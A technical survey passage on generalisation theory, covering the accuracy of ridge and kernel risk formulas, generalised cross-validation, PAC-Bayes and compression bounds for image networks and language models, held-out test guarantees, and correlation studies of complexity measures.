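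Misiakiewicz and Saeed tested the formula on spherical data, where the curves are more complicated. For inputs with 24 coordinates, the eigenfunctions come in blocks with equal eigenvalues, including 24 linear functions, 299 quadratic ones and 2,576 cubic ones. The error can peak when the sample size n is near the number of functions in a block, so it can rise and fall several times as n grows. They used three kernels, no penalty, noise of variance 0.1 and sample sizes from 2 to 20,000, with 50 repetitions at each size. The formula reproduced the curves, including the repeated descents, even for small samples. The theorem's bound on the relative error, with constants set to 1 and logarithms left out, is at least 2/√24, or 41 per cent, at every n.

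They also tested a two-layer network with 60 normal inputs and 120 hidden units with random, fixed weights. The target was noiseless, with a linear and a quadratic part, and the penalty was λ = 0.1/n. The formula needs no estimates from data because the weights determine the covariance matrix of the features. The part of the target that the 120 features cannot represent enters the formula as noise. The predictions matched the average error over 50 repetitions for three activation functions.

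Defilippis and colleagues measured the accuracy of their random features formula. With normal features, kernel eigenvalues s_j = j^(−2.4) and noise of variance 0.1, they fixed either n or p at 3,000 and varied the other. The relative difference between the simulated excess risk and the formula was of order 1/√min(n, p). If the constant is 1, that is about 6 per cent when min(n, p) is 300 and 2 per cent when it is 3,000. For convolutional features, which apply the same weights to shifted copies of the input, the relative difference was also about 1/√min(n, p), or 4.5 per cent when min(n, p) is 500.

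### Proved and observed accuracy

The table gives the sample size at which each proved error term falls to 0.1 if the hidden constants equal 1. This is a 10 per cent error for relative bounds and an absolute error of 0.1 for additive ones. The row for Han and Xu allows a failure probability of 5 per cent.

| Guarantee | Error term | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Han and Xu, normal features | additive, order n^(−1/4) with a logarithm | 1.5 × 10⁵ |
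| Hastie and colleagues, no penalty | additive, n^(−1/7) | 10⁷ |
| Misiakiewicz and Saeed, light tails, positive penalty | relative, log^3.5 n/√n | 1.3 × 10¹² |
| Cheng and Montanari, variance, positive penalty | relative, log⁸n/n | 5 × 10¹² |
| Cheng and Montanari, variance, no penalty | relative, n^(−1/14) | 10¹⁴ |
| Cheng and Montanari, bias, no penalty | relative, n^(−1/28) | 10²⁸ |
| Cheng and Montanari, bias, positive penalty | relative, log⁸n/√n | 7 × 10³¹ |

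The last two rows show that a rate can be a poor guide to the error at a given sample size. The error term for the bias shrinks much faster with a penalty than without one, but the logarithms are so large that reaching 10 per cent takes thousands of times as many samples as it would without them. Without the logarithms, 100 samples would be enough for the bias and 10 for the variance. The errors in the simulations are roughly what the rates would give without the logarithms or large constants.

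A simulation tests only the distribution it draws from, not every distribution that meets a theorem's conditions, so a close match at n = 200 does not guarantee one for a different spectrum or feature distribution. It is still good evidence that the error bounds in the proofs are loose. If error terms such as log⁸n/n described typical behaviour, the formulas would be useless at a few hundred samples, and no published comparison shows them failing that badly.

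The theorem by Defilippis and colleagues leaves out many nonlinear networks, but in tests their formula also worked for networks with tanh, erf and ReLU units. The evidence therefore supports the formulas over a wider range than the proofs cover, although the authors chose the examples and nobody has sampled that range systematically.

### Image data

The distribution of real images is unknown, so a comparison on them tests the formula and its assumptions together. Misiakiewicz and Saeed fitted MNIST digit labels by kernel regression without a penalty, using a neural tangent kernel of depth 5 and two Gaussian kernels of different widths. They again used training sets of 2 to 20,000 images and repeated each fit 50 times. The measured test error followed the formula for all three kernels.

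Defilippis and colleagues tested a random features model with erf units on 300 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, varying the width and the penalty. They describe the agreement with the predicted risk as excellent. They also ran a similar test on 300 MNIST digits. Their error bound does not guarantee such close agreement, because at n = 300 its factor log^3.5 n/√n is about 26, which allows an error of about 26 times the predicted risk even with the other factors at their smallest possible values.

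They also tested the formula with trained rather than random weights. They used gradient descent to train the hidden layer of a network with 8,000 ReLU units on a linear target, for various numbers of steps. They then fitted the output layer by ridge regression and applied the formula using the kernel computed from the trained weights. Misiakiewicz and Saeed report that earlier studies also found accurate predictions for kernels from trained networks. Because such tests take the trained features as given, they show that the formula can predict how well the last layer will do with those features, but not which features training will find.

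### Where the inputs come from

In the MNIST test, Misiakiewicz and Saeed estimated the kernel's eigenvalues and the target's components from 25,000 labelled images, more than the largest training set contained. Defilippis and colleagues used 10,000 images to predict the error of models trained on 300. These tests show that the formula is right when its inputs are nearly right, but they are not forecasts from the training sample. Someone with 25,000 labelled images would normally train on all of them.

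An analyst cannot take the formula's inputs directly from the training sample. Suppose the analyst has 1,000 images and uses the eigenvalues of their kernel matrix. Without a penalty, the equation for λ* requires the recovered shares to add up to n. There are only 1,000 eigenvalues, so the solution is λ* = 0. The formula then gives zero bias and infinite variance, whatever the true values are. An estimate from 25,000 images fails in the same way at n = 25,000, so it becomes less reliable as the training set approaches that size.

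The individual sample eigenvalues are also inaccurate. With 1,000 samples of 5,000 independent features whose true eigenvalues all equal 1, the sample covariance matrix has 1,000 eigenvalues spread between about 1.5 and 10.5 and 4,000 equal to zero. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, found that the sample eigenvalues also converge slowly for features from an image network. How fast the eigenvalues appeared to fall depended on how many images they used.

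Wei and colleagues show that label noise affects ridge regression in the same way as signal in an extra direction with a vanishingly small eigenvalue, so no analysis of the ridge fits can separate noise from a complicated target. This doesn't affect predictions of the test error, which is the same either way, but it makes the split into bias and variance on a real dataset partly a matter of convention.

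### Predictions from the training sample alone

Generalised cross-validation needs none of these inputs. Wei and colleagues tested it on kernels from ResNets, a standard family of image networks with 18 to 101 layers. The features of an image were the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights, so p was the number of weights. Some networks had random weights, and others had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The images came from the datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST, Flowers-102 and Food-101.

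On CIFAR-100, kernel regression on these features misclassified 19.0 per cent of new images, far fewer than the 33.9 per cent for a regression on the network's last layer but more than the 15.9 per cent for the same network after ordinary further training. The gap to ordinary training was wider on Food-101, where kernel regression misclassified 21.3 per cent and the trained network 15.3 per cent. The estimate is for the kernel method's squared error, not the trained network's error rate.

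Across all sample sizes and penalties, more than 90 per cent of the estimates were within 0.09 of the measured test error, in both relative and absolute terms. The estimates were nearly perfect for large values of nλ and slightly off for small ones. They remained accurate where the test error was much larger than the training error, the case that matters for overparameterised models.

The correlation between the estimates and the measured errors ranged from 0.979 to 0.999 across the datasets. Two simpler predictors were less reliable. One, based on the length of the coefficient vector, ‖β̂‖/√n, had a correlation between −0.48 and −0.79, so it ranked the models the wrong way round. The other, based only on the eigenvalues, reached 0.98 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.08 on Fashion-MNIST, even though Wei and colleagues had fitted its two free parameters to the measured errors.

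The interpolator's length fails to predict the test error because it grows faster than √n while the error falls. This growth also undermines some of the theorems. If the labels are almost free of noise, the interpolator is the projection of β onto the span of the data, so β must be at least as long as any interpolator in the experiment. The growth therefore suggests that β is extremely long, perhaps effectively infinite. Hastie and colleagues' error bound for the bias is proportional to ‖β‖², so it would be useless on such data even if its constant were small and its rate fast.

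The eigenvalues alone do not predict the error, because the target's alignment with the directions of large eigenvalue matters as much. Pretraining on ImageNet made the eigenvalues fall more slowly, which by itself would raise the error, but it also improved this alignment enough to lower the error overall.

Wei and colleagues also predicted how quickly the test error would fall as n grew. They estimated how fast the eigenvalues decay from the growth of tr (XXᵀ)⁻¹ with n, which converges much faster than the individual eigenvalues, and used a similar method for the alignment. For the pretrained network on CIFAR-100, they predicted that the test error of well-tuned ridge regression would fall like n^(−0.128), and measured n^(−0.124). At that rate, using ten times as many images reduces the error by a quarter. For a random network on Fashion-MNIST, they predicted n^(−0.195) and measured n^(−0.166),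 a difference that becomes noticeable when n grows by several orders of magnitude.

Their theorem on generalised cross-validation explains only part of this success. With features scaled so that the eigenvalues sum to at most 1, the absolute error is at most about 1/(λ√n). For 50,000 images and a constant of 1, this bound is below 0.1 only if λ exceeds 0.045. The theorem also assumes that the sample covariance matrix behaves as random matrix theory predicts. Nobody can verify this directly for a ResNet kernel, so they checked that two measurable consequences of the assumption agreed.

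### Where the predictions fail

The interpolation threshold is the best-known problem case. The exact values for normal features showed that the limit formula can be wrong by a factor of two there, and even 50 repetitions may not give a reliable average to test it against.

More serious failures occur because the formulas depend on the features only through their covariance matrix. For any dataset, they predict the risk that normal features with the same covariance would have. The assumption that the two risks match is often called Gaussian universality, and it is easy to find data for which it is false.

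Suppose that each sample has its own random scale, so that x_i = a_i z_i, where z_i is a vector of independent standard normal variables and a_i² has mean 1. Daily returns on many stocks behave somewhat like this, since nearly all of them move more on some days than on others. The features are uncorrelated with variance 1, so the formula is the one for independent features. To find the true risk, divide the ith equation of Xb = y by a_i:

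z_iᵀb = z_iᵀβ + ε_i/a_i.

The interpolator is therefore the same as for normal features with noise ε_i/a_i. The bias does not change, but the variance part is multiplied by the mean of 1/a_i², which is always at least 1. If the features have a multivariate t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a standard model of heavy tails, this factor is 2. With 1,000 samples and 5,000 features, the variance part is then 0.5σ², while the formula gives 0.25σ². The discrepancy does not shrink as n and p grow together.

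Generalised cross-validation also fails on these data. When p is much larger than n and there is no noise, its estimate is half the true test error. It divides every training residual by the same average factor, but samples with a large scale need a different correction from samples with a small one. Ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation gives the right answer because it divides each residual by that sample's own factor, 1 − S_ii, where S is the matrix that maps y to the fitted values. An analyst can compute these factors, and if they vary widely, the argument behind the formula does not apply.

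Universality can also make the formula overestimate the risk. Take a single categorical variable with 1,000 equally common levels, coded as 1,000 columns of zeros and ones, and 1,000 samples. The columns have equal mean squares and are uncorrelated in the formula's sense (the product of any two is always zero), so the formula predicts an infinite variance, as it does whenever p = n. But ridge regression with a vanishing penalty just averages the responses at each level and predicts zero for levels that do not occur in the sample. Its excess risk is about 0.37r² + 0.48σ², where r² is the mean square of the target, and it has no peak at the threshold.

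Kernels on low-dimensional inputs can cause a milder version of the same problem. For the Laplace kernel in one dimension, the earlier calculation showed that the formula overstates the effect of noise by 50 per cent. This happens because the interpolator's value between two neighbouring points depends almost entirely on those two points, so the averaging over many weak directions that the formula relies on does not occur. No formula that returns a single number can be accurate for the kernels mentioned earlier whose test error does not settle at any sample size.

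## Error guarantees computed for trained networks

The ridge formulas predict the error of methods with fixed features, so they do not apply to a network whose features change during training. For a trained network, researchers can instead compute an upper bound on test error from the final weights and the data.

### Counting bits

For a classifier fixed before seeing any data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap to √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. This gives the 0.039 quoted earlier for 1,000 samples.

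A trained network depends on the data, but on a computer it is also a string of bits. Before seeing the data, choose a code, meaning a rule that turns strings of B bits into classifiers. The code can describe at most 2^B classifiers. If each of them violates its bound with probability at most δ/2^B, the probability that any of them does so is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the code satisfies

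test error − training error ≤ √((B ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

The formula also holds for descriptions of different lengths, where B is the length of the classifier's own description, provided that no description is the beginning of another.

With ten million parameters of 32 bits each and 50,000 examples, the bound is about 47, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, the network's description can have at most about 1,400 bits, or one bit for every 7,000 parameters. With 1.28 million examples, the limit rises to about 37,000 bits, or 4.6 kilobytes.

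The bound is sharper if the network fits every training example. A classifier with test error above e fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − e)^n. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, a network that compresses to B bits and fits all n examples has test error at most 1 − exp(−(B ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n). To guarantee an error below 0.1 with 50,000 examples, the network must compress to about 7,600 bits or fewer. With or without a perfect fit, the bound is useful only for networks that compress to a tiny fraction of their original size.

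### Priors and randomised networks

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the argument from a single classifier to a probability distribution over classifiers. The analyst chooses a distribution P over the weights, called the prior, before seeing the data. After training, the analyst chooses a second distribution Q, called the posterior, which may depend on the data in any way. The bound covers a randomised network, which draws fresh weights from Q for each prediction. Let T(Q) be its average training error and E(Q) its average test error. One standard version states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

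E(Q) ≤ T(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) when w is drawn from Q, and it measures how much the posterior Q differs from the prior P. If Q puts all its weight on one classifier and P gives that classifier probability 2^(−B), the divergence is B ln 2, as in the previous bound.

If P and Q are normal distributions with the same variance v for every weight, the divergence is ‖w − w₀‖²/(2v), where w₀ is the centre of the prior P and w is the centre of Q. The bound is therefore small if training ends near w₀ and the network tolerates a lot of noise in its weights. The random starting weights are a natural choice for w₀, since they do not depend on the data.

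Langford and Caruana applied PAC-Bayes bounds to very small networks in 2002. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more parameters than training examples, which *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) describes as a milestone. Dziugaite and Roy trained networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on 55,000 MNIST images. Starting from the trained weights, they minimised the PAC-Bayes bound by adjusting both the centre of Q and the noise on each weight.

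For a network with 471,000 parameters, the divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits. A version of the inequality that is sharper when the training error is small bounded the test error at 16.1 per cent, whereas the square-root version would give about 24.5 per cent. For the largest network, with 2.4 million parameters, the bound was 22.3 per cent. For a network trained on random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 nats and the bound was vacuous, as it should be, since the test error was 50 per cent.

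These bounds apply to a randomised version of the network, not the one that ordinary training produced. For the network with 471,000 parameters, the randomised version misclassified 3.4 per cent of test images and the original misclassified 1.8 per cent.

### Compressed image networks

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used existing compression software to shorten the description of a small ImageNet network. They set 67 per cent of its weights to zero, rounded the rest to a short list of values and added noise. The noise reduced the effective size from 452 to 350 kibibytes, because a network that tolerates noise needs less precise weights. With 95 per cent confidence, the noisy compressed network misclassifies at most 96.5 per cent of new images, compared with 99.9 per cent for random guessing among the 1,000 classes. Its training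 error was 35 per cent. The square-root formula would give a bound of more than 120 per cent, so the sharper inequality was essential. Zhou and colleagues estimated that an effective size of about 30 kibibytes would be enough for a sharp bound.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made compression part of training. They kept the random starting weights and trained only a short vector, which a fixed random matrix expands into changes to all the weights. They then rounded the vector's entries to a few learned values, so the random seed and the rounded vector are enough to describe the network. For MNIST, the description took 0.38 kilobytes and the error bound was 11.6 per cent. The bound was 58.2 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 93.5 per cent for ImageNet.

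Their results also show that compression can raise training error. One ImageNet network took 46.3 kilobytes and had an error bound of 94.1 per cent. At this size the square-root formula allows a gap of about 32 percentage points between training and test error, so most of the bound came from the network's training error.

When Lotfi and colleagues trained the prior on one part of the data and computed the bound on the rest, the bounds fell sharply, to 1.4 per cent for MNIST, 16.6 for CIFAR-10 and 40.9 for ImageNet. The method is valid because the prior doesn't depend on the second part. But the posterior barely moved from the prior, so the divergence was close to zero and the bound was essentially Hoeffding's inequality applied to a network on examples it had not seen. Lotfi and colleagues therefore argue that only bounds with a prior fixed before all training are informative about the whole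 learning process.

### Language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to that token. Hoeffding's inequality requires a bounded loss and independent samples, but this loss can be arbitrarily large and the tokens in a document depend on each other.

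Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treated whole documents as the samples. To limit the loss, they mixed the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the V possible tokens. With weight α on the uniform distribution, the loss is at most log₂(V/α) bits, or about 19 bits for a vocabulary of 50,257 and α = 0.1. The range of the loss multiplies the square-root term in the bound, so more smoothing reduces that term but raises the training loss.

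"Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models" proves that a compressed version of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, has an expected loss of at most 12.12 bits per token. Random guessing has a loss of 15.62 bits. The paper also proves that the compressed model's first choice of next token is wrong at most 96.41 per cent of the time. On new text, the compressed model had a loss of 10.53 bits and often wrote ungrammatical sentences. The uncompressed model had a loss of only 4.35 bits, but its bound of 70.76 bits was vacuous because it was higher than the loss from random guessing.

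The following year, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treated tokens, rather than documents, as the data points. The loss on each token, minus its expected value given the preceding text, has mean zero even though the tokens are dependent. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to sums of such terms. The sample size n is then the number of tokens, 1.2 trillion for one of their datasets.

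With so many samples, a model needs only mild compression. LLaMA2-7B, with its seven billion parameters rounded to two bits each, had a bound of 4.28 bits per token, against 14.97 for random guessing, and a bound of 47.5 per cent on its top-1 error rate. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the bounds were 6.39 bits per token and 58.3 per cent. The larger model is better but has a worse guarantee because, at two bits per weight, its square-root term is about 20 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the smaller model.

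The bound averages over the contexts in the data, with a fresh next token drawn after each one, so it does not cover new contexts. LLaMA2-7B has 170 tokens per parameter, so it is not overparameterised if each token counts as a sample. But modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, as Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025).

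Finzi and colleagues also sharpened the token-level inequality. Write C for B ln 2/n, the same ratio as in the description-length bound. The main term in the earlier bound is proportional to √C, whereas theirs, in units of natural logarithms, is

C ln V + u√C + √(2C) + (loss from rounding the weights),

where u measures how much the loss varies from token to token. In their worked example, a model has three bits per parameter, 20 training tokens per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000. The gap is then at most about 2.6 bits per token, added to a training loss of about 2.9 bits. For LLaMA2-7B, the square-root term adds roughly 1 bit, and the sharper inequality would add about a third of a bit.

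They evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, whose training data is public, after rounding the weights to four bits. The bound improved with model size, but they left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because rounding degraded it too much. The guarantee again applies to a rounded and smoothed model and to predicting next tokens in training contexts.

Another approach measures complexity through the model's internal features instead of its weights. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. With 200,000 samples, the bound for GPT-2 small was 14.84 bits, only just below random guessing. With 32,000 samples, it was 20.11 bits, which is vacuous. The token-level bound for the same model, after rounding its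 weights, was 7.61 bits.

### Guarantees for the original network

Two papers from 2026 certify the network that ordinary training produces, without compressing it or adding noise. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, train a second network, the surrogate, for which a good bound is available. They then count how often the two networks give different answers on unlabelled examples that neither used in training. Since the original can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree,

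error of the original ≤ error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement.

The rate at which the original network and its surrogate disagree can be estimated without labels, and an exact binomial calculation converts the number of observed disagreements into an upper bound on that rate. On CIFAR-10, the original network had a test error of 5.84 per cent. With a compressed surrogate, the bound on the surrogate's error was 20.2 per cent and the final bound on the original network's error was 35.1 per cent, so disagreement accounted for over 40 per cent of the final bound.

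Training a surrogate for the network on a random subset of the labelled data gave an error bound of 17.4 per cent on CIFAR-10. The rest of the labelled data serve as a test set for the surrogate, so its complexity does not enter the bound. On MNIST the same method gave a bound of 1.8 per cent for a network with a test error of 0.5 per cent. Earlier bounds based on the size of the weights, computed for the same networks, were above 10⁸ per cent on MNIST and 10²¹ per cent on CIFAR-10.

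In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the training data into five parts and train five extra networks, each on four of the parts. For each extra network, they add three upper bounds. The first is on the error of a simple rule that labels an image by its nearest neighbours in that network's last hidden layer, measured on the part left out. The second is on how often this rule disagrees with the extra network, and the third is on how often the extra network disagrees with the original, measured on unlabelled test images. The smallest total was 12.4 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 44.6 per cent for CIFAR-100, at 95 per cent confidence.

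The nearest-neighbour rule helps diagnose where errors arise but does not tighten the bound. Measuring each extra network's own error on the part left out would instead give a bound that is never larger than the sum of the first two terms. The table compares the CIFAR-10 results.

| Method | Network certified | Examples kept out of some of the training | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues, prior fixed in advance | compressed | none | 58.2% |
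| Lotfi and colleagues, prior trained on part of the data | compressed | labelled | 16.6% |
| Bazinet and colleagues, randomised surrogate | original | labelled and unlabelled | 28.1% |
| Bazinet and colleagues, surrogate trained on a random subset | original | labelled and unlabelled | 17.4% |
| Göring and colleagues | original | labelled and unlabelled | 12.4% |

All the bounds below 50 per cent rely on examples that some network did not see during training.

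Researchers have also begun to compute error bounds for later stages of language-model training. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) gives bounds for small classifiers trained on top of language models, for instance to detect hate speech. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives them for models trained on tasks whose answers a program can check.

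### The held-out test set

The simplest finite-sample guarantee uses held-out examples. Because they were not used to train the network, it can be treated as fixed in advance and each example as an independent trial. With 10,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error within 1.4 percentage points of the measured error at 95 per cent confidence. The guarantee does not depend on the number of parameters and applies to the original network, with no compression or added noise.

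The exact binomial calculation is tighter still when errors are rare. If a network misclassifies 5.84 per cent of 10,000 test images, its true error is below 6.4 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. At the same confidence, the best bound Bazinet and colleagues obtained for such a network was 17.4 per cent.

A training-set bound lets the network learn from every labelled example, but it usually adds a much larger margin to the measured error than a held-out bound does. Suppose an analyst holds out a fifth of the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the training-set margin is as small as the held-out margin only if B ln 2 is at most 4 ln(1/δ), where B is the length of the network's description in bits. At 95 per cent confidence, this allows a description of at most 17 bits, whatever the sample size. With a longer description, the training-set bound can match the held-out bound only if the training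 error is well below the held-out error.

Training-set bounds hold at once for every model the code can represent, so an analyst can choose the model with the smallest bound without any further correction. They also link test error to a measurable property such as compressed size, although researchers dispute how much this link explains.

Held-out data give a wide margin when labels are scarce, 13.6 points with 100 examples. Labels are often scarce when people tune a prompt, the instruction text given to a language model. A code that treats all tokens as equally likely needs about 156 bits for a prompt of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. With 100 examples, the bound on the gap is then 0.75, which is vacuous for a yes-or-no task. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) therefore uses more informative priors. If the prior gave the chosen prompt a probability of 2^(−20), the gap would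 be at most 0.29.

Reusing a test set also weakens its guarantee. If an analyst fixes 1,000 models in advance and tests them all on the same 10,000 examples, a margin of 2.3 points covers all of them. The margin can be much larger if the analyst designs each model after seeing the scores of earlier ones. A score on 10,000 examples has 10,001 possible values, so it carries at most 13.3 bits. By the hundredth model, the analyst's choices may depend on 1,315 bits of information about the test set, and the description-length formula gives a margin of 21 points. This is a worst case, and the dependence in ordinary use may be far smaller.

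Training-set bounds have a similar weakness. Researchers have been refining image architectures on CIFAR-10 for years, so a code or prior built around a modern architecture is not strictly independent of those images.

Both kinds of guarantee assume that new data come from the same distribution as the sample, so a guarantee for a new distribution requires a sample from that distribution. Göring and colleagues used ImageNet-V2, a later collection of 10,000 images in the same 1,000 classes, as such a sample. They certified only the nearest-neighbour rule, applied to features from the pretrained network DINOv2. On the original ImageNet validation images, the measured error was 20.9 per cent and the bound 23.1 per cent. On ImageNet-V2, the figures were 37.5 and 43.0 per cent.

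The bound is further from the measured error on ImageNet-V2 mainly because there are fewer images. Evaluation used a fifth of each set, about 2,000 images instead of 10,000. The rule also had only about eight labelled images per class to compare with, instead of 40, so not all of the rise in error is due to the change of distribution.

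## Whether bounds track observed test error

Held-out data usually give a tighter guarantee than a bound computed from the training set. Training-set bounds are mainly useful because they might explain why a network predicts well, by relating its test error to some property of the network or its training. Researchers test such an explanation by checking whether that property rises and falls with test error.

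### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several image networks twice with the same optimiser settings, once on the true labels and once on random labels. All the networks fitted the random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly or almost perfectly, and training took only slightly longer. On ImageNet, a network learned 95.2 per cent of a million random labels from 1,000 classes. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels until it reached 90 per cent, the rate for guessing.

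Both runs had the same architecture, training algorithm, images and sample size. An explanation based only on these would predict the same generalisation gap in both, but one network's gap was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. This rules out explanations based on the VC dimension of the whole class of networks, or on its Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels. It also rules out explanations based on uniform stability, which limits how much the predictions can change if one sample changes, whatever the labels are.

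*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the classical account cannot be saved by supposing that training reaches only a small, simple part of the class. A simple class could not fit random labels, so the training error on them would have been high. This argument assumes the same class for true and random labels. Bartlett and Long (2021), in *Failures of Model-dependent Generalization Bounds for Least-norm Interpolation*, point out that it leaves room for classes that depend on the data distribution, such as the set of networks that training is likely to produce from true labels.

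In the same experiments, a fully connected network with 1.74 million parameters and a convolutional one with 1.65 million both fitted the true labels perfectly, without a weight penalty or data augmentation. The first correctly classified 52 per cent of the test images and the second 86 per cent. An explanation of generalisation has to distinguish these two networks, and neither the parameter count nor the training error does.

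### Ranking trained networks

A bound that depends on the fitted weights can pass the random-label test, because the weights differ between the two runs. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared more than 40 complexity measures, including many of this kind. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three options each for batch size, dropout rate (the fraction of units randomly switched off during training), learning rate, depth, weight penalty, width and optimiser. They stopped training each network when its loss reached 0.01, so that differences in training loss would not reveal which networks generalised better. With repeats and a second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), they trained over 10,000 networks in total.

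Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by how well it ordered the networks by generalisation gap, using Kendall's rank correlation. The score is 1 if the measure orders every pair correctly, 0 if it does no better than chance, and −1 if it orders every pair backwards. A measure can score well by tracking a single setting. For example, one based on network depth and otherwise random would score 0.36. They therefore also averaged the scores over comparisons in which only one of the seven settings changes, which lowers the depth-only measure's score to 0.11.

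| Measure | All pairs | One setting changed, average | Only depth changed | Only dropout changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.91 | 0 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.76 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 | −0.83 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.82 | −0.36 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
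| True gap plus noise of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The spectral-norm bound, which multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, ordered only about 23 per cent of the pairs correctly. The VC dimension also ranked networks backwards, because deeper and wider networks had smaller generalisation gaps. The best measures were based on sharpness, meaning how small a change to the weights can raise the training error to 10 per cent. Sharpness ordered about 74 per cent of the pairs correctly when each change was scaled to the size of the weight.

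The spectral-norm bound is still informative, because reversing its ranking would order 77 per cent of the pairs correctly. But Jiang and colleagues found that most of the bound's predictive power came from depth, and the reversed quantity would no longer be a bound.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected that averages hide failures (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020). They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with various learning rates, depths, widths and training set sizes, and compared settings that differed in one respect. They trained ten networks with different random seeds for each setting, which gives 100 comparisons for each pair of settings. They discarded pairs whose difference in test error was too small to distinguish from noise, which left only 328 of the 4,000 pairs that differed in width.

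Across 1.6 million comparisons, each of the 24 measures had at least one pair of settings that it ordered wrongly every time. Most measures correctly predicted that more data would reduce the generalisation gap, though some bounds based on weight norms grew with the sample size for small networks. Norm-based measures did best when the learning rate changed. Changes in width and depth were difficult for all the measures, although a few based on PAC-Bayes bounds ordered many of these cases correctly.

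A measure could fail once in thousands of comparisons and still be useful, so judging it by its worst comparison is harsh. The disagreement between the two studies' averages is harder to dismiss. For changes in depth on CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure much better than a coin flip on average, while the earlier study had found several good ones. They note that most of the earlier networks used dropout and theirs did not. A measure's score therefore depends a lot on which networks are in the study.

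More recent work has mostly added to the doubts. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 images from Fashion-MNIST. With stochastic gradient descent, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. Cutting Adam's learning rate to a tenth raised the path norm to 100,000 or more. Changing the optimiser or learning rate in these ways barely affected the test error. Jiang and colleagues' results had given a hint of this, as the path norm scored only 0.05 for changes in the learning rate alone.

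Zhang and Louis found a different weakness in a PAC-Bayes measure that is less sensitive to the optimiser. The measure had nearly identical values for the same network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors differed widely. The earlier correlation study analysed each dataset separately, so it could not have shown this. A bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training labels ranked the three datasets correctly and followed their error curves. But its calculation replaces the network with a Gaussian process, a random-function model with fixed features, so it ignores feature learning and the choice of optimiser.

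Some recent papers still defend sharpness. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that a new version ranks networks better than older ones on several tasks, but it tries several values of the measure's free parameter and plots the one with the highest correlation, which favours the new measure. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) takes scores of about 0.4 for fixed combinations of sharpness and complexity as evidence of limited explanatory power, so it evaluates the two as a pair of numbers.

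### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks of depth five on MNIST training sets of different sizes n, using one image per step, until each network classified 99 per cent of its training images correctly by a fixed margin. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), while two published bounds grew like n^0.68. The bounds divide by √n, but they also contain the distance of the weights from their starting values, which grew like n^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms, which grew like n. The bounds behaved better when training used larger batches.

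Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed a problem in which uniform convergence must fail. Each input has a few signal coordinates that reveal the label y = ±1, and D noise coordinates, where D is much larger than the number of samples n. The noise vector has a squared length of about 32. One step of gradient descent from zero produces a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of y_ix_i over the samples. At a new input, the signal adds 4 to the score in the direction of the correct label, and the noise adds a random amount of typical size 32√(n/D). With 1,000 samples and a million noise coordinates, that typical size is about 1, and the test error is about 4 in 100,000.

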